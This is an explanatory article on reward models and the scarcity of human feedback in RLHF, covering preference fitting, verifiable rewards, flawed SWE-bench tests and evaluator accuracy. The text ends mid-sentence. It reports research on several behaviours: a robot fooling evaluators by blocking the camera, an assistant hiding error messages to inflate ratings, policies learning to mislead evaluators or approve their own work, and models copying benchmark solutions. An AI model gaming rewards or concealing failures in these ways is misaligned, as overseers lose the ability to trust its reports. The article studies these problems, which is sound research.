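# Human feedback as a scarce and uneven resource for training reward models

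## What a reward model does and why people cannot score everything

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge the behaviour of another system. Developers use its predictions as a training signal for work that no program can score, such as a chatbot's advice or a simulated robot's backflip. Training a system this way is part of a wider technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. It later became a standard stage in training large language models. Reward models learn from human judgements, which are slow to collect and sometimes wrong, and for some kinds of work very few people can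 provide them.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm makes the actions that lead to high total reward more likely. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy, and the record of one attempt is called a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to behaviour and so defines the goal of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain how these terms apply to a language model. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible response.

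A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most useful work has no score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give answering emails, software engineering and running a business as examples. They observe that the objective of such a task is available only through the intentions of the person who wants it done. A reward model is an attempt to learn that objective from the person's judgements.

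### The training loop

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the basic design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts and produces trajectories. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the current reward model predicts.
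2. Software picks pairs of short clips from those trajectories and shows them to an evaluator, a person who judges the policy's behaviour. The evaluator marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell". Each recorded judgement is a label, and a label that records which of two clips or outputs is better is a comparison.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

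People continue labelling during training because the policy keeps changing. Clips from an untrained robot, which mostly falls over, are little help in judging which of two decent backflips is better.

Developers of language models usually run the same steps in sequence. They first fine-tune a model on answers that people have written, then ask evaluators to compare responses to the same prompt. For the reward model, Liu and colleagues describe a common construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that produces a single number. The last step trains the policy to maximize

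average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the model before this step, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there to limit over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

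### From comparisons to scores

Evaluators supply comparisons, but the learning algorithm needs numbers. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to output A. For a video clip, it is the sum of the predicted rewards for all the steps. Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that an evaluator will choose A over B is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

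Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, since the formula uses only the difference between them. A gap of zero gives 0.50 and a gap of two gives 0.88. A score therefore means nothing on its own. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct, since it only has to seem better than the alternative.

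Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted probabilities match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[y × log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) × log P(B preferred to A)]

with y = 1 if the evaluator chose A and y = 0 if the evaluator chose B. In the 2017 design a tie counts as y = 0.5, and "can't tell" answers drop out of the data. In the example above, a choice of A costs 0.31 and a choice of B costs 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons by pushing the preferred output's score up and the other's down. The size of the push equals the predicted probability of the choice the evaluator did not make, so an expected choice of A moves the scores with a strength of 0.27 and a surprising choice of B with a strength of 0.73.

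People sometimes err even when the answer is obvious, but the formula assumes they almost never do when the gap is large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random. This lowers a prediction of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and caps every prediction at 0.95.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this method, fitting its reward model to pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry formula and a cross-entropy loss.

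### How little of the behaviour anyone sees

People cannot supply the reward directly because training requires far more judgments than they have time to make. In the Atari experiments of 2017, each training run lasted 50 million timesteps, and human evaluators supplied 5,500 labels. Each label compared two clips of 25 timesteps, so the evaluators saw at most 5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the run. Covering the whole run once would take a million comparisons. At an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, that would take between 830 and 1,390 hours for one policy learning one game, compared with about five hours for the actual labelling.

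The reward model scores every timestep, including the more than 99% that nobody watched. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which labeled episodes train the reward model and unlabeled episodes still train the policy.

This works only if the reward model generalizes. A model that reproduced its 5,500 labels perfectly but guessed elsewhere would be useless. Leike and colleagues note that a lookup table would be enough with unlimited data from the right distribution, but in practice the model has to become accurate with only as many labels as a realistic budget can buy. The better it generalizes, the fewer labels it needs. The labelled sample may also be unrepresentative, because training steers the policy towards whatever scores well, which may be behaviour unlike anything in the labelled clips.

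### Hours, judges and information

Human feedback can be scarce because people have too few hours to give it, because too few people can judge the work, or because each label carries too little information. The remedy depends on which shortage a project has.

Almost anyone can tell whether a spaceship has been hit in an Atari game, but scoring everything would take too many hours. Longer outputs take even more time to judge. Leike and colleagues imagine training a system to write fantasy novels, where a fair judgement requires someone to read the whole book. Plenty of people could do that, but most could not finish one novel in the five hours it took to collect 5,500 Atari labels.

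Extra money and time help less when hardly anyone can judge the work. The same paper lists tasks whose outcomes people struggle to evaluate unaided: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear long after its release. Other work needs experts, who are scarce. Lambert reports that companies that sell labels are limited by how many people they can organize, and that buyers who want labels in mathematical reasoning or coding have to book weeks ahead.

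Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is how a person who cannot do a backflip can train a robot to do one. The exception they give is a yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to produce unless it comes with an explanation.

The shortage of information is less obvious. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and usually much less. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the evaluator as a channel of limited capacity:

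log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Δ is the difference in value that full deliberation would reveal. β is the share of that difference reflected in the choice, given how much attention the evaluator gives. η is a bias towards one option that is unrelated to its value, such as a preference for a familiar format. When β is close to zero and η is zero, evaluators split evenly however large Δ is. Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry fit treats both as near-ties, which is a mistake when, for example, a fluent answer contains a buried error.

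When labelers are less attentive, it takes more labels to tell which of two outputs is better. In Xing's model, the number needed grows with 1/(βΔ)². If βΔ is 0.1, holding the chance of error to 5% takes at least 324 independent labels on that one pair. Halving the attention β raises this to nearly 1,300.

Xing measured these quantities using an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Some participants were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. These numbers do not transfer to language-model labelling, because comparing bars is a different task from comparing essays and the sensitivity figure mixes attention with eyesight. But a single choice between essays probably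 also shows which one is better far more than it shows by how much, because the size of the difference appears only in how often people make the same choice.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking from labels that are right on average. Suppose outputs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Most evaluators choose correctly in every pairing, but the flaw in C is obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. B then beats C by a wide margin, while A beats both only narrowly. In Xing's worked version, the Bradley–Terry fit places B above A because a single set of scores has to account for B's large win. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, and found that no single set of scores explains the win rates (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the result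 weakened when ties counted as half a win.

The amount of information in a judgment also varies from item to item. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts a response that breaks an explicit instruction, where evaluators can be expected to agree, with a pair in which one response is more practical and the other more empathetic, where reasonable people differ. Developers also discard some information they could use. Lambert notes that they often ask evaluators to grade how strongly they prefer one answer, then reduce the grade to a binary choice before training. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* instead has evaluators record the reasons for each choice, which provides more information from each viewing.

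### Accessible feedback

Accessible feedback is feedback that available evaluators can give correctly without spending too much time. Whether feedback is accessible depends as much on the evaluator and the interface as on the task, so the task alone doesn't make games accessible or protein design inaccessible.

The standard reward functions for simulated robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* removed this penalty because people could not see torque in the video clips they judged. A display of joint forces might have let evaluators judge torque, at least if they knew how to read it. For Atari games, the researchers prepared the evaluators instead, telling contractors to play each game for five minutes before labelling any clips.

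The clearest case is a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators estimate depth. Evaluators could then label the same task correctly with almost no extra effort per label.

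Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, based on a survey of 141 papers. Their criteria for good feedback include the time and knowledge it demands, and how much it depends on the task, the person and the design of the interface. The interface may be the least understood of these; Lambert calls its design more of an art than a science. Whether people can judge legal memos, for example, therefore depends on who they are, what they have in front of them and how long they get. The answer can also change during training because people adapt their feedback to the policy they are watching, as Metz and colleagues point out.

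## Deciding whether a program or a person should supply the reward

The source of a task's reward depends mainly on whether a program can compute success and whether a person can recognize it. A reward that a program computes, such as a game score or a test result, is called a programmatic reward. The combinations give four cases:

| | People can recognize success | People cannot readily recognize success |
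|---|---|---|
| A program can compute success | Winning at Pong; solving a maths problem with a known answer | Keeping a simulated robot's joint torques low |
| No program can compute success | A backflip; a good summary | Releasing a new gene into an ecosystem |

When a program and a person can both judge the output, the program is normally the better choice because it is faster. The game Pong already computes a score, and a program can mark a maths answer with a single comparison to the known solution.

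Torque is different because the physics simulator calculates it at every joint and every step, while a video clip shows only where the limbs go. A program can therefore penalize the policy for using force, but a person watching the clip cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* dropped the torque penalty, which made the comparison between human labels and the true reward fair but left nothing in training to discourage wasteful force. It also removed a less obvious programmatic signal, the standard rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls over. Ending the attempt gives the policy information about the goal even when the policy never sees a reward.

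It is hard to write a program that can judge a backflip or a summary. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The program would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a policy can score well on a simple function of those readings without doing what anyone wanted.

Neither a program nor a person can supply a reliable reward for releasing a gene into an ecosystem, at least at first. The effects take so long to appear that a person judging the release on the day would be guessing, and nobody knows how to write a program that computes the right answer in advance.

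Tasks do not always fit in one cell. Leike and colleagues list machine code among the things that people struggle to evaluate, but a program can run the code and compare its output with the expected result. Many requests also fall into two cells at once. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that limits the answer to three bullet points, requires it to name Paris and bans the word "travel". A program can check all three requirements, but a reader has to judge whether the points are worth reading.

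### When judging is easier than doing

Leike and colleagues assume that judging is often easier than doing, in the sense that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They support this assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the class P contains those it can quickly solve. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. With 20 points there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, but checking one of them means looking up only 20 connections. Better methods avoid trying every trip, but all known methods can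 still take exponential time in the worst case. In the analogy, the policy proposes a trip and the person checks it.

The analogy assumes a check that is short and exact, and human judgement is often neither. But it helps explain the exception that Leike and colleagues make for yes-or-no questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes how producing an answer relates to checking one. If a question has one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only check has to try candidates until one passes. With a million candidates, that could take a million checks. A yes-or-no question takes only one, because if "yes" is wrong the answer must be "no", so judging is as hard as answering. Asking for an explanation makes judging easier than answering again, because there are many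 possible explanations and few good ones.

When a task has many correct answers, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If the task is to name two networks with different structures, a policy can give one with three connections and one with four. Checking an arbitrary pair is harder, because the same network can look quite different when someone redraws it. The difficulty of checking depends on how clear the boundary is between right and wrong answers, rather than on how many right answers exist. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but checking one only requires looking at its last digit. A legal memo is probably more like the networks, since many memos would be acceptable and a subtly wrong one can look much like a right one.

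*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the assumption on difficult maths, with language models in place of people. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own work step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps accurately than it had got right. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps that were correct, so its two shares would be equal.

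For matters of taste, the case rests mostly on common experience. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that people recognize the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone match it. It reports a similar pattern in language models, which can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. But there is no objective measure of beauty to check these preferences against.

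Factual claims differ in how easy they are to check. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), some false claims are easy to catch because they conflict with arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification, while others take the same expertise to detect as to answer correctly. In a legal memo, anyone with access to a case database can catch an invented citation, but it takes a lawyer to notice that the memo misreads a real case. Even the standard examples of easy checking are only partly easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei contrasts the years engineers need to build a website like Instagram with the short time it takes to check that the site works. That quick check covers what a visitor sees but would miss a security hole.

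The assumption also compares a person doing the work with a person judging it, whereas in training a machine does the work. Leike and colleagues point to peer review as a case where judging research is much easier than producing it. The researcher Martin Monperrus complains that AI systems now generate full papers in minutes, and that each takes reviewers hours. Both can be right, because reviewing a paper is faster than writing one by hand but slower than generating one with AI, so evaluators can be the bottleneck even when they are able to judge the work.

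### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids that bottleneck by letting a program do the judging. The policy writes several answers to a problem. A program extracts the final result of each and checks it, and training then makes the successful answers more likely. In the notation of Dash and colleagues, the usual reward is

R(y, y*) = 1 if y is equivalent to y*, and 0 otherwise

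where y is the policy's answer and y* is the stored correct one.

In maths, the check is a comparison that allows for different notation, so 0.5 matches 1/2. In programming, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts unit tests, which cover a finite set of inputs, with formal verification, which certifies that a program is correct for every possible input. Formal verification is stricter, but the policy has to supply a proof along with the code, and a working program fails if its proof is incomplete.

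*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties of a good checker: its approvals track the truth, checking takes far less work than producing an answer, and a policy trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, such checkers exist today only in domains with formal rules, such as proofs, program execution and games. That is a large part of why RLVR spread in maths and code. Both fields also had large collections of problems with known answers or tests, so developers could score another attempt using only some computing time.

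RLVR ignores whatever the checker does not examine, including the reasoning. A correct answer earns full reward even if the policy reached it by a lucky mistake. Pan, Liang and Lin point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that an outcome reward arrives only at the end of the response, which makes it hard to tell which step deserved the credit.

The need for a checker also influences which problems developers train on. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that the answers in common training sets are mostly numbers, multiple-choice options and short phrases, because these are easy to mark. When they removed the answer options from a set of maths and engineering questions, the score of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 69.10 to 62.90, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.33 to 55.58. This suggests that multiple-choice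 scores overstate what the models can derive by themselves, although some drop is natural because the questions become harder.

Longer answers also expose weaknesses in the checker. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a rule-based maths checker and o3 disagreed about whether two expressions were equivalent. Human labels agreed with o3 in 158 of them (94.05%). The sample covers only disagreements, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but it shows that a program with fixed rules can judge answers less accurately than a language model, even in maths.

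The qualities that RLVR leaves out matter most for ordinary requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with a checker and training with a reward model on different kinds of prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, models trained with a checker scored 29.9 when the training prompts came from maths and 35.1 when they came from a wider range of subjects. Models trained with a reward model on the same prompts scored 34.3 and 47.8, and one trained with a reward model on chat prompts scored 61.2. More checkable data did not help, as a similar model trained with 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to pick the better answer, so part of the advantage may arise because that model and the reward model rate the same kinds of answer highly.

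### Attempts to check open-ended writing

Several groups have tried to bring the reliability of a checker to writing. The simplest method rewards a policy for using the same word sequences as a good reference answer, as measured by BLEU, a score that developers created for machine translation. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found that this worked poorly. They developed a more selective method, in which a language model reads the reference answer in advance, lists the key points and picks out keywords for each. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the policy's answer and scores each key point as

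length of the longest shared keyword sequence / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the reference contains "risk, refuse, rule, alternative" in that order, and the policy's answer contains "refuse, risk, rule". The longest sequence that both share in the same order has two keywords, such as "risk, rule", so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Small programs also check style, such as length and formatting.

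A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 31.1 across five benchmarks of open-ended tasks when trained with this method, 28.8 with a reward model and 23.8 with BLEU. Jiang and colleagues also report a substantial advantage over plain imitation of ten times as many reference answers, but imitation scored 30.5, only 0.6 points lower. The method also does not check whether an answer is true, so a paragraph could use every keyword in the right order and still get the facts wrong.

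Dash and colleagues instead break each request into a checklist and have a language model decide whether the answer meets each item. The reward is the fraction of items met, so an answer that meets two of three items gets 2/3. This gives the policy something to learn from when no answer is perfect, but it also rewards incomplete work. Their method raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, by up to 11.1 points. When the policy checked its own answers without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps because it learned to approve almost everything.

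*POLARIS* (2026) applies a similar idea to long stories. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,388 prompts paired with published stories, and a stronger language model scored each new story on 16 main aspects of storytelling and two catch-all ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) returns to reward models and aims to learn a reward that recognizes expert writing. All of these methods still depend on someone's judgement of good writing, through the reference answers, the checklist or the scoring model.

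### Errors in the tests

A programmatic reward also takes human labour, since someone has to write the checker and test it. This can be harder than judging a single answer, because that person has to anticipate every answer that should pass. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the long-standing finding that lists of acceptable answers are incomplete, so exact matching marks some correct answers as wrong. It found the same problem when language models wrote the lists, and showed that the error carried over into the reward used for training.

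The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that researchers built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code and has to write a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which come from the project developers' own change. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 of these problems reviewed by three software engineers, a total of 5,097 reviews, and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified.

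Many flaws survived the review. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded implementation details that the task description did not require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix with any other name failed.
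- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failure. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500.

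OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers per task also reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This figure would be expected to be lower, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass as broken.

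The two reviews disagreed most about tests that were too easy. Weak test coverage was the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models had by then passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those passes came on broken tasks. Some of those fixes may have been good, but models could also have passed because of weak tests, a lucky guess or a memorized solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

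These benchmarks measure finished models, but developers also use the same kind of tests as a reward during training. A test that is too strict gives a correct solution zero reward, making the policy less likely to repeat it, while a test that is too weak rewards unfinished work. The program makes the same mistake every time, so more attempts do not average it out.

### Comparing the hours

Developers put up with these problems because a checker can save so much human time. Suppose an engineer spends 4 hours writing a checker that then scores 10,000 attempts. That is 1.44 seconds of human time per attempt. If a person judged each attempt for 5 minutes, the total would be 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, which is 208 times as much. The two methods would take the same amount of human time at 48 attempts, and beyond that the checker would take less.

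This depends on one checker working for all the attempts. A program that compares maths answers can check thousands of problems, but a set of software tests usually fits a single task. If the 10,000 attempts covered 500 programming tasks, writing tests at 4 hours per task would take 2,000 hours, and people could judge every attempt in less time. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro avoided this work by taking tests from existing software projects. OpenAI traces many of the flaws to that choice, because the projects' developers wrote the tests to confirm one specific change, not to accept every valid solution.

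A reward model can apply what it learns from a limited number of human judgements to many attempts. If 1,000 judgements of 5 minutes each were enough to train one, the labelling would take 83 hours, compared with 833 hours for people to judge 10,000 attempts themselves. Judging a million attempts would take people more than 83,000 hours, while the reward model might need few extra labels. How many it needs depends more on how hard the judgement is to learn and how much the policy's behaviour changes during training than on the number of attempts.

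*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) estimates that its reward models cut human interaction by roughly a factor of 1,000. In its Atari experiments, about five hours of labelling cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. At those prices, reducing the number of labels further would have saved little.

A reward model can sometimes replace a checker. *Where and What to Reward?* found that most of the improvement on checkable tasks did not require a reward for correctness, and that a reward model produced similar gains. A developer whose users ask for both calculations and advice might therefore use one reward model for everything, or a checker where one exists and a reward model for the rest.

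Using a reward model trained on human feedback sacrifices some accuracy. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated choosing the best of 4,096 outputs using a score that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. This achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect score would have given. Training can do worse, because the simulated errors were random, while a policy can learn to seek out a reward model's errors. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of evaluators' random mistakes, but if most evaluators miss the same flaw, the reward model will learn to miss it too.

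## Testing whether people can judge the work reliably

Developers can find out whether evaluators tend to miss the same flaws before buying thousands of labels. Human labels are reliable when five conditions hold:

1. The evaluator can see whatever matters to the judgement.
2. The evaluator has time to take it in.
3. The evaluator knows enough to assess it.
4. Evaluators share a criterion for what makes one output better than another.
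5. Training has not shaped the output to look better than it is.

Most studies report only the agreement rate, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same label. A low rate indicates that at least one condition has failed, but evaluators can agree often and still be consistently wrong.

### From agreement to accuracy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. Their labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate sample, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers and hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers and easiest pairs.

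Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found similar rates of agreement on a much wider range of requests. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test that the first group had to pass, agreed 77.3% of the time.

To turn agreement into accuracy, suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each evaluator finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

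agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate of 73%, the square root is about 0.68 and p is about 84%. The equation has another solution, 16%, because evaluators who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as evaluators who are right 84% of the time. Only outside evidence can rule out the second solution.

Accuracy determines how much information a label carries. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, one label carries

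1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A comparison that is 90% accurate carries 0.53 bits of information, versus 0.37 bits at 84% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60%. One comparison at 90% accuracy therefore carries about as much information as 18 at 60%.

Label errors also limit how well a reward model can score. If 84% of the labels are correct, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of them. In one experiment, the reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained matched 72.4% of the labels from their own labelers, which under the same assumptions means the models were right about 83% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because a reward model can also match labels by reproducing the evaluators' mistakes.

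The formula overestimates accuracy when some items are harder than others. Suppose evaluators are 95% accurate on half the items and 65% accurate on the rest. They agree with each other on 72.5% of items overall, so the formula puts their accuracy at 84%, but their real average is 80%.

Published agreement rates are also hard to compare because papers treat ties differently. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement with researchers, they left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports agreement of 0.72, counting half a point when one of the two annotators called a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same label 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, only one of them called a tie.

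### What voting can and cannot remove

Asking several people about each item and taking the majority answer reduces independent errors. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If evaluators make errors independently and each is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. Weak evaluators gain less from voting. At 60% accuracy, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and it takes about 40 people to reach 90%.

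Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels on comparisons that enough labelers had shared, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The gain may look small because the researchers also made mistakes, which limits how high agreement can go. If each researcher was right 84% of the time, a majority that was right 93% of the time would match a researcher on only 79% of items. The observed 77% is close to what independent errors would produce.

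Voting works when people make mistakes on different items, because the others outvote whoever is wrong. If a shared bias leads most people to the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong too. Suppose the worse output looks better on one item in five, and evaluators choose it 84% of the time, while on the other items they choose correctly 84% of the time. Two evaluators still agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 70% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 76% of the time, and adding more evaluators cannot raise that above 80%.

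One such bias is a preference for agreeable answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Adding evaluators with the same bias would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

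The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled evaluators because they couldn't see the gap on camera. Software assistants raise the same problem, since users can't see much of the work they do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of people who rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read.

In a simple case, an assistant installs graphics software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log does not mention the installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

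Some made-up values show how this goes wrong. A skipped installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user has to discover it later. If evaluators think a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation, they value the log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3. They therefore prefer the silent log to the visible error, even though a hidden failure is worse. The preference reverses only when they put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

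Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. Distrust causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the work will reward long, detailed logs, even though users would rather not read them. The policy then learns to produce these logs, which makes it less useful but keeps the evaluator from underestimating it.

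They prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best. Their experiments used simulated evaluators on two small installation tasks, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it happens with real people.

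Knowing what evaluators believe about the part of the work they cannot see is not always enough to learn what they prefer. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to discard errors, so no number of labels can show which kind of assistant the evaluator would prefer. When Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into reward learning, training found the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck.

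For some of these cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler change of training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. A reward model trained on the full record can learn that the instruction to discard errors earns approval. Training it on the log alone prevents this, and the model might later judge full records as a person would. The paper claims only that this could work in theory.

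Seeing only part of the record does not necessarily lower agreement among evaluators, because those who see the same incomplete log tend to make the same mistake. Researchers can detect the problem by showing evaluators the full record and checking whether their labels change.

### Too little time or knowledge

Evaluators who don't have time to finish a text have to judge from the part they have read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators also saw a language model's argument for one of the answers. Even before that model was trained with RLHF, they were wrong 41–43% of the time, close to the 50%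 expected from guessing. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

In a second task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They were wrong 31.3% of the time. They could write and run their own tests, but in a trial they wrote an average of only 2.4 per program, with simple inputs. The benchmark averages 34 tests per problem.

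Wen and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with a longer time limit, so these error rates cannot be attributed to a lack of time alone. Varying the limit would help separate a lack of time from a lack of knowledge, because extra minutes help evaluators who have not finished reading but do much less for those who do not understand the subject. A lack of time can also show up in the data as more errors on longer items or many evaluators reaching the limit.

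Evaluators who lack knowledge may simply guess, which brings agreement close to chance. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), people recruited online chose which of two texts would better bring about a target outcome. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.170. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

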